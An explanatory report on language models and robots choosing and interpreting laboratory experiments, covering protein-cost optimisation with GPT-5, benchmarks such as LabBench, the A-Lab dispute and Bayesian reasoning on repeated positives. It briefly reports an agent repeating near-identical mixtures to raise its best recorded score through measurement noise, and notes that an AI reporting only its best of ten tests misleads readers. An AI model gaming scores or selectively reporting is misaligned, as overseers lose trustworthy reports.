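Experts are harder to beat than random choice. Shields and colleagues compared an optimiser with 50 chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the data, which none of the chemists found. On a much simpler problem, choosing a single temperature, the acceleration factor over people was only 1.3. Adesiji and colleagues find that the acceleration tends to grow with the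 number of variables. The enhancement peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, after which random choice begins to catch up.

Only seven of the 33 values that Adesiji and colleagues list come from studies in which both methods ran physical experiments. Nineteen come from replaying tables of old results, and seven from simulations. A replay limits the optimiser to recipes that someone has already tried. Published values may also be too favourable, because a team whose optimiser did no better than chance has little reason to publish a benchmark. Only about 40 percent of the 111 papers on self-driving laboratories in the survey reported one. The median of 6 is best read as the typical advantage over random choice in successful projects.

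### Language models as experimenters

Language models can now choose experiments as well. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare physical comparison, in which a Bayesian optimiser and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used the same robot. The task was to mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water until the mixture absorbed light the same way as a target. Each method had 48 attempts at each of three targets. The optimiser matched one target in 21 attempts and another in 34, but never matched the third. The agent matched the same targets in 10, 23 and 11 attempts. On the two targets that both methods matched, the optimiser needed 2.1 and 1.5 times as many attempts as the agent.

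Part of this gap comes from how the campaigns began. The optimiser spent its first 12 attempts on random mixtures, while the agent had matched two of the targets by its eleventh attempt. The prompt did not mention colour, but the agent started with an equal mixture of all four liquids and then tried each liquid alone, which is a sensible way to learn how dyes combine. An optimiser with the same start might have done better. Each method also had only one run per target, so luck could account for some of the difference. Late in its runs, the agent repeated nearly identical mixtures to try to get a better reading from measurement noise, which can improve the best recorded score without improving the recipe.

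The agent in this task received a numerical result after every attempt, but some earlier agents made poor use of such feedback. Hur and Lee cite tests by Gupta and colleagues (2025), who shuffled experimental results before returning them to language-model agents and found that the agents' choices often did not change. An agent that chooses the same experiments with real or shuffled results is relying on its training, so the closed loop does not improve its choices.

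Choosing the next experiment is harder still when an agent must work from a folder of laboratory records and the goal is to understand something. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks based on real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives the records available at the time of the decision and must commit to a next step. Graders then apply 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent, and the other three agents scored between 18 and 30 percent.

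The agents were better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. Together, the five agents passed 47 percent of the criteria about identifying what something was, and 21 percent of those about choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In one task, a compound that kills cells had switched on a signalling pathway, and nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second.

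Reilly and colleagues then took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each. In the cell-death task, the hint was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. This is close to the information rule, since it favours the experiment whose result would differ most between the rival explanations. With the hints, GPT-6 Astra got all five decisions right, which suggests that it had the relevant knowledge but did not apply the rule unprompted. But people who knew the answers wrote the hints, and the model attempted each hinted task only once.

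LabBench is small, and each agent attempted each task once, so the 95 percent intervals for the two top-scoring agents run from about 33 to 49 percent. The benchmark's makers also reworked any task that an AI solved too easily, which lowers the scores. The answer key records what one laboratory chose, and another choice might have worked as well or better. Gamow Labs, the company behind the benchmark, offers to produce more such tasks for partners, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI models need them. The gap between interpreting and choosing is more persuasive than the overall score, because the scores for both come from the same agents and tasks.

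### Inside the GPT-5 and Ginkgo run

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI and Ginkgo project that is one of the largest tests so far of a language model choosing physical experiments. People chose the problem and the goal, which was to make the green protein at the lowest cost per gram. GPT-5 then designed the mixtures, one 384-well plate at a time.

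Each plate tested 78 recipes in four wells each, using 312 wells. Another 48 wells held purified green protein at known concentrations, which let the software convert brightness into grams per litre. The remaining 24 wells held positive and negative controls. Before a design could run, software checked its layout, controls and number of replicates, and checked that the ingredients were in stock and the volumes were allowed. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed, because some failed these checks. In some rounds the team also used AI grading to pick among the designs that passed.

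Ginkgo's staff wrote the machine protocols, and other software filled in each plate's recipes. Robots dispensed the liquids, sealed the plates, usually kept them at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured the glow. When the cloud laboratory was busy, plates sometimes waited up to 30 hours. GPT-5 received the yields, wrote notebook entries about them and designed the next batch.

Its early notes included criticism of the scatter between matching wells. Staff brought the median scatter down to 17 percent by diluting some stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and by changing others to stop ingredients from settling out. After that, 90 percent of the plates from the initial screening had a scatter below 30 percent. With four wells per recipe, a scatter of 17 percent leaves an uncertainty of about 8.5 percent in each average and 12 percent in the difference between two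 recipes. One plate could therefore reveal large effects but could not reliably rank recipes with similar results.

The run had six rounds:

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked without examples or earlier data |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 had the first results |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA template and better cell extract; GPT-5 had internet access, analysis tools, fuller data and the rival paper |
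| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | The team selected designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

Smith and colleagues report a total of 480 plates and 29,527 recipes for these rounds, slightly more recipes than the sum of the individual rounds. The whole project took six months, used over 580 plates and tested 36,000 recipes.

The staff found serious design errors on two of the 480 plates. On one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a base solution to make room for more ingredients, which pushed the total above the 20-microlitre limit. In what appears to be the same case, Scientific American reports that the model set the amount of water to a negative number and that Ginkgo ran the plate anyway with a slightly larger volume. The team then added a check to prevent a repeat. On the other plate, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand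 when it converted nanolitres to microlitres. Every well ended up with only glucose and ribose as added ingredients, and none produced any protein.

Two in 480 is a low rate, but the software had already rejected other faulty designs. The rate also counts only errors that made a plate unusable, not plates that ran correctly but taught the team little. King points out that a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment or create a hazard, whereas here both mistakes wasted some plates and reagents.

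### What the $422 figure measures

The best recipe made the green protein for $422 per gram, compared with the previous record of $698 from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. The yield also rose by 27 percent, to 3.04 grams per litre. Smith and colleagues used the same ingredient prices for both recipes, but took Jewett's figures from the published paper instead of a side-by-side run. Some of the gain could therefore come from differences between the two laboratories, such as the quality of the cell extract. Running Jewett's recipe with Ginkgo's extract and instruments would show how much of the gain came from the new recipe.

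It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5, because the biggest improvement came in round 4, when the new template and extract were introduced at the same time as the model's new tools and reading material. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that Jewett called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own. Before it saw Jewett's paper, GPT-5 had already proposed replacing an expensive group of ingredients with cheaper precursors, a swap central to Jewett's result. However, all the top recipes contained nicotinamide, which was in Jewett's recipe but not on GPT-5's list of priority additions.

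The cost breakdown is further evidence of the staff's contribution. Cheaper reagents account for only $34 of the $276 saved per gram of protein. The rest came from spending less on cell extract and DNA, which made up more than 90 percent of the cost of Jewett's recipe. The top recipes used less of both per litre, but Ginkgo's standard protocol had set those amounts. The higher yield also spread the cost over more protein, but that yield depended on the improved template and extract as well as the recipe.

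The run also doesn't give an acceleration factor, because no other method searched the same mixtures under the same conditions. Buntz notes that Jewett's team had tested 1,231 recipes, compared with more than 29,000 in GPT-5's six rounds. The two projects had different starting points, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 searched less efficiently. A few plates of random recipes, or a Bayesian optimiser running alongside, would have provided a baseline. Giving GPT-5 shuffled results in one round would have shown how much it was learning from the data.

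The yields depended heavily on the container. The $422 recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in 2-millilitre tubes, 0.66 in 96-well plates and 0.29 in the 384-well plates that the robots used for the search, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid in small wells. Staff ran the tube tests by hand. At the yield in the 384-well plates, the same recipe would cost about $4,400 per gram. The small plates were also not a very accurate proxy for the tubes. Of the six finalists, the recipe that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the small plates. Other recipes that would have done well in tubes may have yielded too little in the plates for anyone to retest them.

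OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that its results cover one protein and one cell-free system. The team also tested one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins, and detected six on a gel and nine with a more sensitive assay. The recipe can evidently make other proteins, but the saving on the original green protein is a poor guide to their cost.

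The run is also weaker evidence about individual ingredients than its size suggests. In the last round, recipes with spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 was searching for good recipes, so it may have tended to add spermidine to mixtures that were already better in other ways. Only three of the six finalists contained it, and the $422 recipe did not. Smith and colleagues say that the model's explanations of such patterns are plausible but need further experiments. A single plate testing a few fixed recipes, each with and without spermidine, in randomly assigned wells could provide much better evidence about its effect.

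## How measurements are read, and misread

After a robot has run a plate of protein mixtures, a plate reader measures the brightness of each well. Software converts brightness into grams of protein by calibrating against samples of known concentration, then fits a model to the results, for instance to estimate how much spermidine changed the yield. Finally, a person or an AI interprets the estimate. An error in the conversion, the model or the interpretation can lead to a wrong conclusion, even if the robot followed every instruction.

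### Errors and the controls that catch them

Suppose a well with no green protein reads 200 and a well with 1 gram per litre reads 5,200. If brightness rises in a straight line between them, then

protein (grams per litre) = (reading − 200) / 5,000

and a reading of 2,700 corresponds to 0.50 grams per litre. If the reader's lamp then dims by 10 percent, the same well reads 2,430 and the formula gives 0.45. This is drift, a change in an instrument or reagent over time. Averaging more wells doesn't remove it, but measuring the known samples again at the end of the run would reveal it.

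Other errors need other controls:

| Step | Common error | Control that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | Noise: matching wells differ by chance | Several wells of the same mixture |
| Raw reading | Plate-edge effects: outer wells dry out or warm up faster | Control wells spread over the whole plate |
| Raw reading | Contamination: stray DNA, microbes or liquid from another well | Blank wells that should give no signal |
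| Calibration | Drift: the instrument or a reagent changes during the run | Known samples measured at the start and end |
| Model fit | A model that cannot describe the sample | A point-by-point look at the misfit, and fits of rival models |
| Interpretation | Interference: an ingredient changes the signal without changing the quantity of interest | The ingredient added to a known amount of finished product; a second method of measurement |

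Plate-edge effects matter because many wells are on the edge, 36 on a 96-well plate and 76 on a 384-well plate. If a well loses 5 percent of its water, everything dissolved in it becomes about 5 percent more concentrated. A laboratory that put all its spermidine mixtures in the outer wells would be measuring the effects of evaporation along with those of spermidine. Random positions, or a layout like Adam's, prevent this.

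Interference is harder to notice because it affects every well with the ingredient in the same way, so the repeats agree. A compound might itself glow, absorb some of the light, or make the green protein shine more brightly. To check spermidine, a laboratory could add it to a known amount of finished green protein. If the glow increases, at least part of the apparent gain in yield comes from interference rather than extra protein. A gel, which separates proteins by size, would give a second estimate of the yield that does not depend on the glow.

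Drift is easy to mistake for noise, and some AI models do. AI Scientists' Last Exam is a benchmark in which seven language models ran 4,079 physical experiments in two automated laboratories. The organisers introduced a hidden pipetting error partway through some runs. DeepTech's article *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that the models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. In one run, Claude retested an old recipe, got a clearly different result and concluded that the system had changed. But it kept combining data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Another model, Kimi, also saw that its results were inconsistent, but attributed this to noise and never recovered.

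Measuring the same reference mixture in every round would have made the change easier to recognise. If its reading normally varies by 2 percent and is suddenly 10 percent low, chance is an unlikely explanation. The model would then have to discard the earlier data or correct for the shift.

### The Z-factor

Before a laboratory tests thousands of samples, it needs to know whether one well is enough to tell an active sample from an inactive one. Drug-screening laboratories often answer this with the Z-factor. The version below, usually written Z′, uses only positive controls, which should give a strong signal, and negative controls, which should give almost none:

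Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₊ + σ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average readings of the positive and negative controls, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. The plain Z-factor uses the same formula with the test samples in place of one set of controls.

Suppose the positive controls average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 60, and the negative controls average 200 with a standard deviation of 20. Then

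Z′ = 1 − 3 × (60 + 20) / (1,000 − 200) = 0.70

Almost all the positive controls should read above 820, which is three standard deviations below their average, and almost all the negative controls below 260. The gap between 260 and 820 is 70 percent of the distance between the two averages, so Z′ is 0.7. An assay with no scatter would have a Z′ of 1, and at 0 the gap disappears. By convention, 0.5 or more is good enough for screening with single wells. If both sets of controls scattered by 17 percent, as matching wells typically did in the GPT-5 and Ginkgo run, Z′ would be only 0.24.

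A good Z′ means only that an assay can detect large effects. In the example, a recipe that raises the reading from 1,000 to 1,050 changes it by less than one standard deviation, so a single well could easily miss the gain. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 13 of every 10,000 inactive samples would also read above 260 by chance. Z′ depends only on the controls, so it cannot show that a particular test compound glows.

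### The A-Lab's claim

All these controls work only if someone has thought of the right alternative explanation. A dispute over the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, shows what can happen when software interprets results without taking an alternative explanation into account.

In November 2023, the laboratory's team reported in Nature that the laboratory had made 41 novel materials from a list of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71 percent. With some human help, the number rose to 43. Google DeepMind had just published predictions of up to 2.2 million stable crystals, far more than chemists could make by hand, so a laboratory that could test predictions this quickly would have been valuable.

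*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the A-Lab worked. The lab's team took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. They chose entries missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which has about 200,000 entries for known materials. An AI proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products by X-ray diffraction. Software then analyzed the diffraction pattern to determine whether the synthesis had worked. If it had not, the software changed the recipe and the robots tried again.

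The team counted a synthesis as a full success if the target made up more than half of the product by weight. Seven of the 43 compounds fell short and were counted as partial successes. Leeman and colleagues point out that a 50 percent threshold is unusual in solid-state chemistry, where people who report a new material normally try to make it pure. Impurities add their own peaks to the pattern and make the composition hard to measure.

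### Why different crystals can look alike

A crystal consists of atoms in a repeating arrangement, which forms stacks of parallel layers. When X-rays hit it, waves scattered from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles:

2d · sin θ = λ

where d is the distance between layers, λ is the wavelength of the X-rays and θ is the angle at which they meet the layers. A powder contains tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so each layer spacing can produce its own peak. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacings. Their heights depend on which atoms are in the layers, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

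One of the A-Lab's targets was Mg₃NiO₄, which has three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. The predicted crystal is ordered, meaning nickel always occupies particular positions in the repeating pattern. A disordered crystal has the same metal positions and the same three-to-one ratio, but magnesium and nickel are scattered over those positions at random.

The repeating unit is about 4.2 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For X-rays from a common copper source, which have a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, the formula gives a θ of 10.6 degrees. Charts show twice this angle, so a peak could appear at 21.1 degrees. But another layer of atoms lies halfway between each pair of layers, and it scatters waves exactly half a wavelength out of step. In the disordered crystal, every layer has the same average composition, so the waves cancel completely and no peak appears.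 In the ordered crystal, layers with nickel alternate with layers without it, so the cancellation is incomplete and a small peak remains. The main peaks appear in both patterns.

The height of that extra peak grows roughly with the square of the difference in electron count between the two metals. Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium has 12, a difference of 16. Iron and chromium differ by only two, so in an otherwise identical crystal the ordering peak would be about 64 times weaker, and noise could easily hide it.

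To read a whole pattern, chemists use a method called Rietveld refinement. Software calculates the pattern that a proposed structure should produce and adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common score for the misfit is

R = √[ Σ w(observed − calculated)² / Σ w(observed)² ]

where the sum runs over every point in the pattern and w gives more weight to the more precise points. A lower R means a closer fit, but Leeman and colleagues warn that no value of such a score can show by itself that a structure is even approximately right. Slightly wrong peak shapes can raise the misfit as much as a peak that the model misses altogether, although the missing peak may mean that the whole structure is wrong. The score can also improve just because a less symmetrical structure has more quantities to adjust.

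### The critique

Leeman and colleagues, chemists at Princeton University and University College London, went through all 43 compounds. They found problems in the analysis of 35 of the 36 full successes. For 24 of the 36, the prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and the measurements provided no evidence that the atoms were ordered. For 18, the fit was too poor to identify the product from the pattern. For eight, the structure in the fit differed from the one the team had predicted. Three compounds were already in the database of known materials. Some compounds had several of these problems.

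Mg₃NiO₄ is one of the clearest cases because its ordering peak should have been easy to see, and it was absent. The size of the repeating unit also provides a check on the composition. In mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, it changes in nearly a straight line between the values for the pure oxides, 4.214 and 4.172 ångströms. The A-Lab's product had a value of 4.203, so

nickel share = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

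This is close to the one quarter in the recipe. The robots had probably combined the ingredients in the right proportions, but the product was a type of disordered mixture that chemists had studied for years.

Other diffraction patterns could not have shown whether the product was ordered. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the main sign of ordering would have been a peak at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's data started at 10. For MgTi₂NiO₆, ordering adds no new peaks and only slightly changes the heights of existing ones. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the published fit left several peaks unexplained, while Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious ones with two of the starting powders and two known compounds. Five more targets were relatives of the pigment Naples yellow, and other chemists had described disordered versions of them in the 1980s.

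Leeman and colleagues trace many of these errors to the predictions. The usual way to calculate whether a crystal is stable requires a definite atom at every position, so it can't easily represent two metals sharing positions at random. They note that the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds of this kind. A search for materials that are in the Materials Project but not among known crystals therefore tends to find ordered versions of compounds that chemists have made only in disordered form. The A-Lab's software also started from the ordered prediction when it analyzed the results. This systematic error affected both the choice of targets and the test of whether the robots had made them, so repeating the synthesis would have led to the same mistake.

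The A-Lab team reported that where disorder seemed to explain a poor fit, they had refitted the pattern with a disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues object that this changes the prediction to match the data, and that most of the disordered versions were already known.

The critique by Leeman and colleagues also has limits. They worked from the published charts, recovering each pattern by adding the fitted curve to the plotted misfit. They acknowledge that this gave them poorer data than the original and that their own fits could be improved, and they did not refit all 43 patterns. More importantly, a lack of evidence for ordering does not prove disorder when X-rays can barely distinguish the two. In such cases they prefer the known disordered compound because it explains the data without assuming anything new. That is a sensible default for someone claiming a discovery,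 but it is fairer to call the claims about compounds like MgTi₂NiO₆ unproven than wrong.

By their count, the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets, or 5 percent. Other groups had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so none was a new discovery. They still give the predictions some credit, because DeepMind's copy of the database dated from 2021 and did not yet include these compounds.

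### The replies and the correction

According to Leeman and colleagues, the A-Lab's group responded to early criticism by conceding that the system did not meet human standards, but maintained that the system could quickly prove that a substance can be made. Chemists could then improve the synthesis and study the material in more detail. The group also said that the compounds were new to the A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues rejected both points, arguing that the data did not prove that the substances had been made and that the words "novel materials" in the A-Lab paper's abstract were misleading.

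The team later reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and Nature had reviewers assess the new analysis. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report in *Author Correction* that the platform had reached the right conclusion for 36 of its 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone, so the team removed them from the total. It also dropped Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which it had included in the training data by mistake, making the compound a poor test of whether the system could find unfamiliar ones. According to the correction, the team had called the materials new because they were new to its platform, and they were "not necessarily new to science."

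If the dropped compound is also removed from the list of targets, the corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63 percent. The critique also counts 36 full successes, but they are a different group. That group excludes the partial successes and includes two compounds that needed human help, whereas the correction counts the successes that remained after the reanalysis.

The word "discovered" combines three claims that need different evidence, and Mg₃NiO₄ does well on only some of them:

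| Claim | Evidence it needs | Mg₃NiO₄ |
|---|---|---|
| The robots made a compound | A pattern that leftover starting materials cannot explain | Supported: the spacing of the atoms lies between those of the two separate oxides |
| The compound was the target | A better fit than rival structures, and a measurement of composition | Partly supported: the proportions match, but the ordering peak is missing |
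| The target was new | A search of earlier work that includes disordered versions | Not supported: this family of mixed oxides was well known |

The correction maintains that the A-Lab made most of its targets but no longer claims that they were new to science. The A-Lab counted 36 successes and its critics counted three, probably partly because they define the target differently. A disordered version of a material can count as a success if the target is the right elements in the right general framework, but not if it is the predicted arrangement of atoms. Leeman and colleagues argue for the stricter standard because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The distinction matters in practice if the ordered crystal was predicted to make a good battery material and the robots have made the disordered one.

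The reanalysis reread the original patterns, so it could not supply evidence they lacked, but other measurements could. X-ray spectroscopy can estimate how much of each element a sample contains, although in an impure sample it gives an average over everything present. Neutron diffraction can distinguish some metals that are almost indistinguishable by X-ray diffraction. Leeman and colleagues cite earlier work that used it to show that nickel in certain phosphates is slightly more likely to occupy the smaller of two positions, so a real crystal can also be partly ordered.

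These checks take time and could cancel out much of the gain from faster synthesis. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but that people still have to verify and interpret its results. Researchers currently know only what went into a reaction and what came out, but the laboratory is installing a furnace system that will track reactions while the powders are heating.

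### How well AI reads raw data

The A-Lab used software designed for one type of measurement. General-purpose AI models can now attempt to read many types, and in November 2026 OpenAI released BioBasicsBench to test this, using 100 routine laboratory tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that earlier benchmarks relied on charts and images selected for scientific papers, and may miss the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations of everyday work.

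DeepTech reports that OpenAI built the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. A model might receive a photograph of a gel, a plate of bacterial colonies, a microscope image or a set of instrument readings. It has to interpret the data, find errors and judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion. With extra reasoning enabled, GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7 percent of the available points, compared with 43.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that a higher score does not mean a model can make reliable judgments in a laboratory. It says models still need to get better at reading images, checking controls and considering the experimental context.

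In one of the failed tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to use a gel to choose a bacterial colony. The laboratory had copied a stretch of DNA from each colony, and the bands on the gel showed how long the copies were. The model correctly saw two different band patterns, but it matched them to the wrong identities and picked the wrong colony. A laboratory that followed this advice would grow the wrong bacteria, and later experiments with them could give clean, repeatable but misleading results.

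In another task, the model counted the colonies on a plate and got a total about 12 percent too high. It had missed some real colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies. These mistakes partly cancel out in the total, so the model made more of them than the 12 percent suggests. For example, if there were 100 colonies and it missed 10, it would have to count 22 empty spots to reach 112. The total might still be good enough for a rough estimate of how many bacteria survived a treatment, but a robot using the same reading to pick colonies would sometimes try to pick from an empty spot.

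Models also have trouble deciding what kind of answer fits the data. In one part of AI Scientists' Last Exam, they had to work out a substance's pKa from light-absorption spectra. The pKa is the acidity at which half of the substance's molecules have given up a hydrogen ion, and substances that can give up more than one have a pKa for each. The best model passed 12 of 18 attempts and the worst passed two. Some wrong answers came from poor numerical estimates, but in others the model reported the wrong number of pKa values. Each step in the fitted curve represents one pKa, so a model that chooses the wrong number of steps can fit the curve carefully and still get the chemistry wrong.

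In one case from LabBench, a test of laboratory decisions by Reilly and colleagues, all five agents misread charts of DNA fragment sizes. The laboratory was using an enzyme to cut DNA into fragments for sequencing, and the agents had to use the charts to choose between two sets of conditions. One chart had a peak at 210 DNA letters and few long fragments. The other had a peak at 238 letters and a broad shoulder of fragments reaching beyond 1,000, which was DNA that the enzyme had not cut properly. The laboratory chose the conditions with the cleaner distribution, but every agent chose those with the larger peak and ignored the shoulder. When given a hint to judge the whole distribution, GPT-6 Astra made the laboratory's choice, but its score on the full task rose only from 35 to 40 percent.

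## How much a positive result should change belief

Chance can produce a positive result for a false claim even when a robot runs the experiment and software reads it without error. How much a positive result should raise confidence depends on the claim's prior probability, the test's power (the probability of a positive result if the claim is true) and its false-positive rate (the probability of a positive result if the claim is false).

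### One positive result, then two

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 additives for a protein mixture, and 50 of them, or 5 percent, really raise the yield. The laboratory's test has a power of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. On average it will give positive results for 40 of the 50 useful additives and for 47.5 of the 950 useless ones. So 40 of the 87.5 positives are real, and the probability that any one of them is true is about 46 percent. In general,

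P(true | positive) = prior × power / [prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate]

A positive result here has a 54 percent chance of being wrong, even though the test's false-positive rate is 5 percent, because useless additives outnumber useful ones by 19 to 1. People often assume the two percentages are the same.

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommends writing the formula in odds, which makes repeated tests easier to follow:

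odds after = odds before × (power / false-positive rate)

The odds that an additive is useful start at 1 to 19. One positive result multiplies them by 0.80/0.05, or 16, raising them to 16 to 19, or 46 percent. A second independent positive multiplies them by 16 again, to 256 to 19, or 93 percent. A third would bring the probability to 99.5 percent. The results are independent if, among useless additives and useful ones separately, a positive in the first run doesn't make a positive in the second more likely.

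The multiplier depends much more on the false-positive rate than on power. Raising power from 80 to 100 percent would increase it only from 16 to 20, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5 to 1 percent would increase it to 80. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) illustrates this with AI systems that reconstruct what a person saw from brain activity. Suppose 95 percent of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90 percent of spurious ones, because the image generator nearly always produces realistic pictures. A realistic picture then multiplies the odds by only 1.06. A harder test is to use the reconstruction to pick the true image out of 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions succeed 90 percent of the time and spurious ones 1 percent, success multiplies the odds by 90. For the same reason, a fluent explanation from a language model is weak evidence if the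 model explains false results just as fluently.

### Errors that repeat themselves

Now suppose that 2 percent of the useless additives always test positive in this laboratory, perhaps because they glow themselves. The other 98 percent test positive 5 percent of the time, by chance. If p is the prior, w the power, a the chance false-positive rate and s the share of false claims that always test positive, then after k positive results in a row

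P(true) = p·wᵏ / { p·wᵏ + (1 − p)·[ s + (1 − s)·aᵏ ] }

For two positives, this is 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.95 × 0.02245), or 60 percent instead of 93 percent. Repeating the test shrinks aᵏ quickly but doesn't change s. Of the 950 useless additives, only about two would pass both tests by luck, but 19 would pass every time.

A different laboratory with different equipment would have its own 2 percent, probably made up of different additives. The table compares repeating the test in one laboratory with running it once in each of several:

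| Positive results in a row | One laboratory, no shared error | One laboratory, 2% shared error | A different laboratory each time, each with its own 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 93% | 60% | 88% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 57% | 99% |

The third positive in the same laboratory slightly lowers the probability that the additive is useful, because a useful additive has a 20 percent chance of failing each test while the 19 misleading ones never fail. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case with an imaginary Roman pot. A chemical test for British clay is right 70 percent of the time, but 1 percent of pots come from workshops whose methods make the test positive 90 percent of the time, wherever the pot was made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95 percent after five positives in a row, then falls towards 50 percent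 with further positives because an unusual workshop becomes the more likely explanation.

In the additive example, ten positives out of ten would leave the probability that the claim is true at only 22 percent. Eight out of ten would make the claim almost certain, because an additive that always tests positive can't produce the two negatives. Real errors are rarely that consistent, but an unbroken run of positives from an assay that should miss one true effect in five is a reason to look for a fault.

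The benefit of a second laboratory depends on how much the two have in common. King warns that a shared software defect could lead several laboratories to the same false result. Two laboratories that buy spermidine from the same mislabelled batch would also agree. One laboratory can gain some independence by changing its reagents or measurement method. If the budget allows only one more run, changing whatever is most likely to be wrong is usually more useful than repeating the first run exactly.

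Laboratories rarely know the shared error rate s in advance, but they can estimate it by testing claims they know to be false. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend putting these negative controls through the whole procedure, including the rule for choosing which result to report. If a laboratory tested 200 inert additives twice each, a 2 percent shared error rate would produce about four double positives, while chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5.

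### The dispute over published findings

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this reasoning widely known by applying the same formula to whole fields of medical research. In one example, researchers search 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60 percent power, a result that just reaches the usual 5 percent threshold raises a variant's probability of being one of them from 1 in 10,000 to only 12 in 10,000.

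Ioannidis also added a term for bias, u, the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive, for instance by choosing a favourable subgroup. Using values he considered plausible, he estimated that a positive result from a large, well-run trial is true about 85 percent of the time if the prior is 50 percent. For small early-phase trials, the figure is about one in four. It is about one in five for exploratory studies of disease in populations, even with good power, and far lower for searches through thousands of genes.

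Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected that nobody can know the priors the conclusion depends on. Goodman and Greenland (2007) wrote the most detailed critique, also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. They called the argument partly circular because the bias term weakens every study so much that the only designs to end above 50 percent are those that start there. They also objected that the model records only whether a result passed the threshold and ignores the exact p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the claim is false.

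The p-value objection matters in practice. Suppose measurement errors follow a bell curve and the test has 80 percent power at the 5 percent threshold. A result exactly at the threshold multiplies the odds by only about 2.4, which raises a 5 percent prior to 11 percent. A result known to have a p-value below 0.001 multiplies the odds by about 300, which raises the same prior to 94 percent. The 46 percent figure is an average over all positives, strong and weak.

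In a reply under the same title, Ioannidis (2007) answered that the equations work with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He also derived a ceiling. Even if chance errors disappear completely,

highest possible P(true) = R / (R + u)

where R is the prior odds. The shared-error model has the same ceiling when power is perfect, with s in place of u. For odds of 1 to 19 and an s of 2 percent, it is 72 percent, however many times the laboratory repeats the test. To get above 50 percent, the bias has to be smaller than the prior odds. So the dispute is largely about how common bias is, which the formula can't settle.

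Ioannidis also argued that findings in "hot" fields, where many teams pursue the same question, are less likely to be true. Goodman and Greenland replied that more studies produce more false positives but not a larger share of them. Both arguments can be right because they concern different evidence. If ten teams test a claim with a 5 percent prior, a positive result from any one team, taken on its own, still raises the probability that the claim is true to 46 percent. But if readers learn only that at least one of the ten teams got a positive result, the probability is only about 12 percent, because a false claim has a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive in ten tests. An AI system that runs ten tests of a claim and reports only the best one puts its readers in the same position.

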